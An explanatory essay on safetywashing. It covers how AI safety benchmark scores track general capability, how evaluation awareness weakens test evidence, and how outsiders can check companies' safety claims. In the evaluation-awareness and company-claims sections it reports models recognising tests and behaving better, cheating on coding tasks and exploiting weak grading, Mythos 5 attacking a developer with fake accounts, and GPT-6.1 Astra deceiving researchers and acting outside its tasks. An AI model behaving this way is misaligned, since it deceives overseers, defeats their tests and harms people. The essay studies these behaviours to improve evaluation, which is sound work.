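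A broad definition of "safety" includes harms that a narrow one would miss, such as emotional dependence, which few older machines could cause and engineers therefore had little reason to plan for. But it also makes safety-washing easier, because a company can let the public mistake a more polite chatbot for progress against catastrophe. Fearnley and Habli quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers.

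One proposal is to ask developers to state which harms they mean by "safety", without settling on a single definition. They could do this in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A school buying a chatbot could ask for one. If the safety case covers hate speech and biological weapons but not students who stop learning to write, the school can ask the developer about that.

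## Testing whether a safety score measures safety

Developers often support a safety claim with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. These scores can be accurate but misleading. For example, a company might double the computing power it uses to train a chatbot and do no safety work. The new chatbot would know more than the old one and so repeat fewer popular myths, which might raise its score on a truthfulness benchmark from 60 to 75. The company could truthfully advertise a 15-point gain on a safety test, although it had only made the chatbot more capable.

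*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Ren, Basart and colleagues, examined how many safety tests allow this. It shares its title with the forum post that popularized the term. The study measured each test's capabilities correlation, which is how closely models' scores on the test follow their general ability.

### How the measurement works

Ren and colleagues worked in four steps:

1. They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. They rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread, so that none counted for more just because its scores varied more.
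2. They combined each model's 12 scores into one. Models that do well in mathematics usually do well in medicine too, so a single weighted sum can capture most of the differences among them. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models out the most. The resulting sum, called the first principal component, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as the measure of general ability.
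3. They scored the same models on each safety test, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between ability and safety. It compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A safety test that correlates this strongly with ability tests adds little to what they already show. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.4 low.

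They reported about two dozen safety measures for language models, and around half followed ability closely. These are some of the results:

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
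| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids common American stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
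| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

QuALITY and GPQA are in the table because researchers use them to study a safety problem, how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. But the tests themselves consist of hard questions, and in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used GPQA as one of their two measures of ability.

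The contrast between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI is more informative because it shows that a model can identify what is right without acting on it. More capable models did better on ETHICS but somewhat worse on MACHIAVELLI, where they had a chance to gain from behaving badly. The strong negative result for biological weapons is unsurprising because the test counts dangerous knowledge against a model, and more capable models have more knowledge of every kind. But it does show why a better truthfulness score can't establish that a model is safer overall, since the same increase in ability that removes myths from its answers may also make it more useful to someone trying to poison people.

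Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis with the computing power used to train each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26, and got similar results. For many of these tests, a company could therefore expect to raise its safety score by training a model with more computing power.

### How a test mixes safety with ability

Calibration shows how this happens. A well-calibrated model is right on 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, can be split into two parts. One is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and the other shrinks as the model's answers become more reliable.

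A model that always gives its confidence as 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time has a gap of zero. The second part is 0.6 × 0.4, so its total is 0.24. Another model that always gives 95 percent but is right only 90 percent of the time is overconfident, yet its total is 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.09. The overconfident model gets a much better score because it is right more often.

Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy among chat models. When they measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.20. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but it is misleading for ranking different models.

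### How safetywashing arises

Ren and colleagues describe three ways a gain in ability gets counted as a gain in safety. People tend to treat anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research, even if the same paper by other people would look like ordinary work on ability. Companies under pressure from the public or regulators report whichever safety scores went up. Researchers who need money describe their work as safety research because some donors pay for that.

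A test's creators can't easily prevent its misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of ambiguous questions, for which the right answer is that nobody can tell. In a second set, the text supplies the answer. The creators included the second set only for comparison, and scores on it correlated with models' ability at 0.77. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had presented those scores as a safety result.

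*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists. It found that accuracy on the bias test BBQ was often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Across the models tested, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

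### Reading a correlation

Two invented safety tests show what an evaluator can learn from this method. Five models have ability ranks from 1 (least able) to 5 (most able), and each test ranks the models from 1 (least safe) to 5 (safest).

| Model | Ability | Safety on test A | Safety on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| X | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 2 |
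| Spearman correlation with ability | | 0.9 | −0.3 |

With five models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S/120, where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. On test A the squared differences are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On test B they are 4, 9, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120, or −0.3.

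If a company launches a sixth, more capable model, an evaluator should expect it to do well on test A even if the company did no safety work. A high score is therefore poor evidence of safety work, though the company may have done some and the test may still measure something useful.

Ability does not explain the ranking on test B, so high scores must have another explanation. Safety training is one possibility, but test B might instead measure politeness or nothing at all, since random scores would also usually have a low correlation with ability.

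Five models are also too few to rule out chance. They can be ranked in 120 orders, and 41 of those give a correlation of −0.3 or lower, so chance alone would produce one that low about a third of the time. Only five orders, about 4 percent, give 0.9 or higher, which makes test A's result harder to dismiss as luck.

Correlations based on only a few models have temporarily misled researchers. Wang and colleagues compared a test of whether models recognize harmless behavior with a test of whether they refuse to do harm. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

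With 26 independent models, chance would produce a correlation beyond 0.4 in either direction about one time in twenty, so chance is unlikely to explain the strongest results in the 2024 study. The weak correlations are not clearly different from zero. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble each other, so these 26 models provide less information than 26 independent ones would.

### What later studies changed

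Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, on 53 models. They confirmed that several kinds of safety test, including tests of ethics and bias, were more closely related to ability tests than to one another. The main patterns held when they analyzed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

They also found that safety tests with the same label often ranked models differently, so a company could do well on one test of refusing harmful requests and badly on another. This need not mean that either test is bad, because "refusal" may cover several different things. Format also complicates the comparison. Tests graded by a second language model tended to agree with each other, whatever they were supposed to measure. Scores on a multiple-choice safety test may therefore correlate with scores on multiple-choice ability tests partly because some models handle that format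 better.

A safety test can have a low correlation with ability and still have other faults. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score for refusing harmful ones, and only a separate test with harmless requests shows that it refuses those too. In R-Judge, another benchmark, models read records of what AI agents did and judge whether the behavior was unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, better than five of the 21 real models with valid results.

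The method has led most directly to a better test in the area of honesty. TruthfulQA scores models on knowing facts, while MASK, the test xAI used on Grok, scores them on honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that across 27 models, factual accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with training computation. Honesty did not improve in the same way, so a company can't count on a bigger model to raise its MASK score.

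### Comparing a model with and without the safety measure

A property that improves with ability can still matter. A medical chatbot that invents fewer drug doses is safer for patients, whether the improvement came from safety work or more computing power. The maker can say that the chatbot invents fewer doses, but it would need more evidence to credit its safety program. Ren and colleagues conclude that if a problem is likely to shrink as models improve, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that will remain or get worse. That advice is reasonable, though the problem can still harm patients who use the current chatbot.

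A correlation across models also can't show the effect of a particular safety measure. If every developer installed a filter that added ten points to its model's safety score, the models would stay in the same order and the correlation would not change. A test with a correlation of 0.9 could therefore still detect the benefit of a good filter.

To find that benefit, an evaluator has to compare the same model with and without the measure. Suppose a company's old model scores 60 on a safety test and its new one scores 80. If the new model scored 76 before its safety training, the training added only four points. The remaining 16 came from other changes, most likely greater ability.

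*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides a real example of a gain in honesty that model size can't explain. Steering changes the signals inside a model while it writes, without retraining it. On MASK, the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave honest answers 53.6 percent of the time without steering and between 75.5 and 81.2 percent with it, depending on the method.

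The evaluator also needs to test both versions for ability, since safety training can raise a safety score by making a model worse at everything. AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score and the second-lowest score on GPQA. It may have refused more often, or tried to do harm and failed. If a company's safety training raises the AgentHarm score and lowers ability by a similar amount, the evaluator should check how many of the uncompleted tasks the model refused.

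Outsiders rarely have a copy of the model without its safety training, but they can compare models of similar ability from different developers. This is weaker evidence because the models differ in many other ways. Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Large scored 47 and 44 percent on GPQA, but 0.78 and 0.24 for safety on AgentHarm. The small difference in GPQA scores can hardly explain a gap that large. The order reversed on R-Judge's measure of recognizing harmless behavior, where the Llama model scored 0.11 and Mistral's scored 0.50, so a buyer asking which model is safer would have to specify the kind of safety.

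Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule to hold the model constant would last. Early image recognition researchers developed measures that controlled for ability, but later researchers drifted away from them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks designed so that ability doesn't affect the score. An evaluator can ask for both such a benchmark and a constant model, because even a well-designed benchmark can't separate the effect of a safety measure from other changes to a model.

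### Models that suspect a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. If it recognizes the test, it may behave better than usual. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless during testing and act differently afterwards, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness of being tested. Capability could then raise safety scores in a second way, by helping models recognize tests.

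A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weaker the evidence from a safety test can be when a model recognizes the test. An evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes her test. An unsafe one passes 10 percent of the time if it mistakes the test for real work, and 90 percent of the time if it recognizes the test. After a pass, she should put the chance that the model is safe at 91 percent if it did not recognize the test, but at only 53 percent if it did, which is barely above the 50 percent she started with.

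Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of the runs of a pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That Chinese news report covers findings the UK AI Security Institute published on December 2, 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The figure comes from a single test, and a model that considers the possibility may reject it, or accept it and behave no differently. But evaluators can no longer assume that such a model will mistake a test for real work.

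Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and had a second model judge whether awareness of a test had shaped an important choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the second model found such an influence in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit's good results.

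Comparing a model's behavior with and without a cue can help here too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment that gave models a programming task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. On peralice's full set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but it seemed to exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 in a task without such an obvious trap. Someone who saw only the results from the full set would have overestimated how much more honest Fable 5.2 was.

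Knowing that they are being tested doesn't always make models look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with their behavior in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The wrong purpose moved its score in the opposite direction from the right one. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures speed might ignore a warning that it would follow in real use. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, which outsiders can't do without its records.

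Even experts with good access can disagree about why a model improved. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real developer during an AISI test in July 2026, newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

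Bad behavior is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating it as important evidence even though a company could argue that its model misbehaved only because it thought the victims were simulated. When they recreated the July incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often decided, for unsound reasons, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

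## Checking a company's safety claims from outside

A test score describes a model, but the company decides which tests to run, which results to publish and whether to release the model anyway. Outsiders therefore have to judge the company too. They can watch what it does when safety costs it money, and look for reviewers who have seen evidence it has not made public.

### Costly signals

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that will damage the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if it backs down. Geoffrey Hinton sent one when he left Google to warn about AI, and companies can send them too.

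An expensive act is good evidence that a company is careful only if it would cost a careless company more. Suppose an outside audit would win a company $20 million in new business. The audit would cost a careful company $5 million and a careless one $50 million, because the careless one would have to fix what the auditors found or lose customers when they published it. Only the careful company gains by inviting the auditors, so the invitation is good evidence of care. If the auditors only wanted to read the company's written policies, the audit might cost either company $5 million. Both would then invite the auditors, so the invitation wouldn't help customers tell which company was careful.

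The CSET paper distinguishes four kinds of signal by when the sender pays. The last column adds a way in which each could mislead.

| Kind | When the sender pays | AI example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models | Breaking the promise costs little |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | A large facility for testing AI | The facility also helps to build products |
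| Installment costs | In the future, as the commitment continues | Accounting for how a data center uses its AI chips | The company stops when people lose interest |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later gains can offset them | Research on models that people can interpret | The research pays for itself, so a careless company would do it too |

AI developers tried to bind themselves by promising to pause. Four leading developers have since weakened their promises, and investors bought Anthropic's shares in a record offering nine months after it weakened its own. Anthropic seems to have suffered less for breaking its promise than people who relied on that promise would have expected.

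Amodei argues that Anthropic has made sacrifices for safety in other ways. In October 2026 he answered Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed actions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes both men's lists. Amodei's list includes support for California's AI safety law, strict filters on biology questions, the delayed release of Mythos, a clash with the Pentagon, and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, the weaker safety policy, and a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law.

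Some of Amodei's examples are better evidence than others. Anthropic lost a contract when it refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, and a company that cared only about money would probably have accepted. Refusing Chinese customers also costs money, but it keeps the model away from companies that might learn from it and compete. Mowshowitz accepts that the actions on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations compelled it to take several of them. A list of sacrifices also can't show how often a company faced the same choice and took the money. Calvin's list provides some of that information, although Amodei replies that the computing deals are ordinary business and came before his call to slow down.

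### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, however, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

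OpenAI had already spent the money to train the model, so in deciding not to release it, the company gave up whatever sales and prestige the release would have brought. It could recover part of that loss by using the same research in its next model, which makes the loss closest to a reducible cost. The loss was also smaller than it first appears, because OpenAI had other new models to sell. Gangwar notes that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

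A company with no interest in preventing catastrophe might have made the same decision for several reasons:

- An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product. A customer who asks it to tidy a folder does not want it to open her email.
- OpenAI's agents had already attacked outside systems in the Hugging Face incident. Another attack, by a model that OpenAI knew to be unruly, could have brought lawsuits and new regulation.
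- The announcement came 20 days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a public argument about reckless AI companies, so restraint was good publicity.
- If OpenAI expected to have a better model within weeks, it had little reason to support a flawed one.

Each of these explanations is compatible with a sincere concern for safety, but together they make the decision weaker evidence of it. Suppose an observer thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful company would shelve such a model 80 percent of the time. If a careless company would do so only 10 percent of the time, she should raise her estimate that OpenAI is careful from 50 to 89 percent. If business reasons would lead a careless company to shelve the model 40 percent of the time, she should raise her estimate only to 67 percent.

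She could learn more from OpenAI's scores for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, along with a passing mark the company had set in advance. If GPT-6.2 passed the test that GPT-6.1 failed, the passing mark would be a real standard. If OpenAI had changed the test in between, the delay would look more like ordinary product scheduling. She would also want to know whether employees kept using GPT-6.1, because a deceptive model can do damage inside a company even if the company never sells it.

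### The AI Safety Index

Single decisions are hard to interpret, so some outsiders compare companies across many practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. For the summer edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, mostly from public sources such as system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. xAI did not answer, though it had for earlier editions.

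Seven experts then graded the companies in six domains. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, counting an A+ as 4.3 points, then averaged the six domains.

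| Domain | Main subjects | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and outsiders | C+ | C+ | C+ | D− |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B− | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | Rules that link risks to safeguards | B− | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling much more capable AI | D+ | D+ | D | F |
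| Governance | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | B | C | C− | F |
| Information sharing | Disclosure, incident reports, positions on regulation | B+ | B− | B− | D |
| Overall | | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |

The top three companies all did best on sharing information and worst on existential safety, where the six other companies failed. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Those three scored above an F on existential safety because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate." Another criticized companies for relying on interpretability, because "detection is not prevention." A developer who detects a model's plan to deceive users still needs a way to stop it.

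Anthropic only matched OpenAI on existential safety, despite its founders' fears. Its overall lead in the Index comes from other domains, especially governance. Anthropic's greater disclosure and better internal rules are good reasons for a customer to choose Claude, but the grades are little evidence that her choice makes a catastrophe less likely. The institute notes that companies could be accused of safety-washing if they promote a product as safer than its rivals when the difference is marginal for the largest risks.

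The panel also found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that some developers paid the outsiders who tested their models. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after the model had been used widely inside the company. According to the panel, no company had run a trial on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause harm. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of this kind for biology, so those trials may have involved other models or taken place after the Index's cutoff.

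#### How far to trust the grades

The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge of these companies. Three of the ten indicators for information sharing give companies credit for cooperating or agreeing with it: answering its survey, endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, and having leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Companies can earn credit on the third by warning of danger, even if they do nothing about it.

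If the reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, those three would determine 5 percent of the overall score, or at most about 0.2 points. Through them, the institute's views could explain about half of Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI, but not its 2-point lead over xAI.

The experts' own opinions could have a larger effect. People who worry about extinction will probably grade plans for preventing it more strictly than people who don't. But a strict panel lowers every company's grade, so the order of the companies is more reliable than the grades. Small differences deserve little weight in any case, since the institute gives OpenAI an overall C+ in its text and a C in its table for the same score.

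A more serious weakness is that the Index relies on public documents and surveys. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. A developer that publishes a lot can therefore outscore one that is more careful but says less. For example, the Index can't assess how much companies spend protecting their models from theft, because they rarely reveal it. Scores on some of the benchmarks it uses may also correlate strongly with models' general capabilities. The June cutoff excludes some of the most informative events of the year, including OpenAI's decision to shelve a model.

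### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three catastrophic risks from its models: misaligned models, AI that automates AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. On misalignment, it argues that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities," meaning the ability to do serious harm without getting caught. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model tried to cause one. Anthropic also asked Claude, its own model, to review the assessment, which can catch mistakes but is hardly independent.

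METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument about misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight." Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop METR from publishing it, but did neither. The reviewers didn't change any conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

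Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

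Their reason for agreeing matters because models keep improving. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having dangerous hidden aims and, if it has them, a 1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe undetected. The overall risk is 1 in 1,000. If its successor is just as likely to have such aims but has a 40 percent chance of being able to act on them undetected, the risk rises to 1 in 25, even though the company's safety work has not become worse. An argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe undetected no longer holds once models are capable enough to do so. It also doesn't support a claim that the company knows how to make powerful AI safe.

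Anthropic removed from the public version some examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to remove such examples, since describing what monitors miss may help someone evade them. But the public could learn that the omission mattered only because someone outside the company had read both versions.

A later review shows how much a redaction can matter even when every published statement is true. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought the real figure might plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators,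 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two." The second phrase could also describe a speedup of 1.2, which would be much less worrying.

METR had far more access for that work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This is a sensible safety precaution, and it also protects trade secrets.

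METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. This is a useful term for any outside review. Readers still can't check the evidence, but they know that it exists, that an outsider has seen it and that the company chose to withhold it. METR's independence is also limited, because it needs companies' cooperation to see private evidence. A company can refuse to invite a reviewer back, which gives the reviewer some reason to soften its criticism.

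### What the law adds

Companies can decline to take part in a survey or a review, but US advertising law requires them to have evidence for an objective claim before making it. This requirement is called substantiation. The FTC considers whether the seller had a reasonable basis for the claim, which depends partly on how much evidence experts in the field would want and how much harm a false claim could do. A seller that says tests prove something must have those tests. The FTC's case against Workado over its AI detector rested on the substantiation requirement.

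The rule does not cover puffery, which is vague praise that reasonable customers don't take as a statement of fact, such as "the best coffee in town." The word "safe" can fall on either side of the line, depending on what a buyer would understand by it:

- "Our chatbot refuses 99 percent of requests for help with nerve gas" is an objective claim. An expert can write the requests and count the refusals.
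- "Safe for children" has no number, but parents would reasonably take it to mean that the chatbot won't have sexual conversations with a ten-year-old. A regulator can test that.
- "Safer than ChatGPT" calls for a comparison of both products, and the seller has to specify the kind of safety it means.
- "We put safety first" is probably puffery, unless the company backs it with a specific promise that it then breaks.
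- "Our technology will secure humanity's future" is a prediction that nobody can test, so a court would probably treat it as opinion.

The law is therefore stricter about modest claims than enormous ones. A company that overstates its detector's accuracy by 20 points risks an investigation, while one that promises to save civilization probably doesn't. The requirement to substantiate claims applies to advertising, and most warnings of catastrophe appear instead in interviews, essays and testimony. But if an advertisement uses a specific claim of danger to sell a product, the seller needs evidence for both the danger and the remedy.

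Three states have passed laws aimed directly at companies that build the most advanced AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) set out their main requirements:

- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.
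- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.
- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 with similar rules. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state had required before.

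California's law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. In principle, this covers a company that exaggerates a danger as well as one that hides it. Exaggeration would be difficult to prove because experts disagree widely about the risk.

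These laws turn some voluntary disclosures into duties. If a developer stops publishing its safety framework because a competitor has stopped, it breaks the law. But the developers still write the frameworks themselves. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own rules, a company can easily pass by having lenient rules, such as xAI's old limit on dishonesty. The AI Safety Index warned that the new laws will matter only if states enforce them strictly and don't let companies treat them as paperwork.

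The Illinois audits may also never happen. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have replaced much of this state law with national rules, some stronger and some weaker. If Congress passed a similar bill before 2028, it could cancel the audits before the first one was due. The three laws apply only to frontier developers, so they don't cover brain implants, household robots or AI detectors. The FDA will decide whether Neuralink's implant is safe and effective for patients, but no agency will assess whether it protects humanity from AI.

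### Eight questions for an outsider

The four questions about a danger and its remedy are hard to answer directly, but an outsider can break each into smaller questions that public evidence can often settle.

Is the danger real?

1. Do informed people who gain nothing from the product also see the danger?
2. Would the seller still name this danger if it sold something else?

Does the product act on its cause?

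3. Can the seller explain, step by step, how the product prevents the harm?
4. What result would show that the product had failed, and has anyone independent looked for it?

Does it work at the needed scale?

5. How many people or systems must use it, by when, and how close is the seller to that number?

Is the world safer on net?

6. What risk does the seller add, and does it count that risk in public?
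7. What has the seller given up for safety that a careless company would have kept?
8. What evidence has the seller withheld, and has an outsider seen it?

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview does well on several of these questions. Neuralink does badly on them when judged as protection against superintelligent AI, though its implant may be an excellent medical device.

| Question | Claude Mythos Preview | Neuralink as protection against AI |
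|---|---|---|
| 1. Disinterested support | Strong: a British government institute confirmed the model's unusual abilities | Many researchers fear superintelligent AI, but few see implants as the answer |
| 2. Danger without the product | Probably: Amodei feared advanced AI before he had a company, though this warning came with a product | Yes: Musk warned about AI two years before he founded Neuralink |
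| 3. Mechanism | Clear: find a flaw, confirm it, repair it, install the repair | Weak: a faster link gives AI no reason to care what people want |
| 4. Test of failure | Partial: outsiders can count repairs, but not easily credit them to this program | None: tests of cursor control measure something else |
| 5. Scale | Mixed: the partners' software runs worldwide, but people repair flaws slowly | Very far: a few dozen users, when the argument needs a large share of humanity |
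| 6. Added risk | Partly counted: Anthropic admits that it speeds up the field | Hardly counted: Musk also builds the AI he warns about |
| 7. Sacrifice | Some: months of general sales, though selected customers could pay for access | None evident: the medical business supports the company |
| 8. Withheld evidence | Details of unrepaired flaws, but the institute tested the model itself | Peer-reviewed results from the human trials |

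Good answers can't simply be added up, because some questions depend on others. Musk does well on the second question, which suggests that he didn't invent the danger to sell implants. But if the implants don't act on the cause of the harm, they won't help, however sincere he is and however many he sells.

The most important open question about Mythos Preview is whether the benefit of faster repairs outweighed the added pressure on competitors. Anthropic could help measure that benefit by comparing how quickly its partners repaired serious flaws with how quickly similar organizations without access did.

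Neuralink's supporters could run an experiment too. They could program an AI agent to misbehave at random moments, ask volunteers with implants and volunteers with keyboards to supervise it, and count how often each group stops it in time. If the implants made no difference, Musk would have to explain why they would help people stop a far more intelligent AI.
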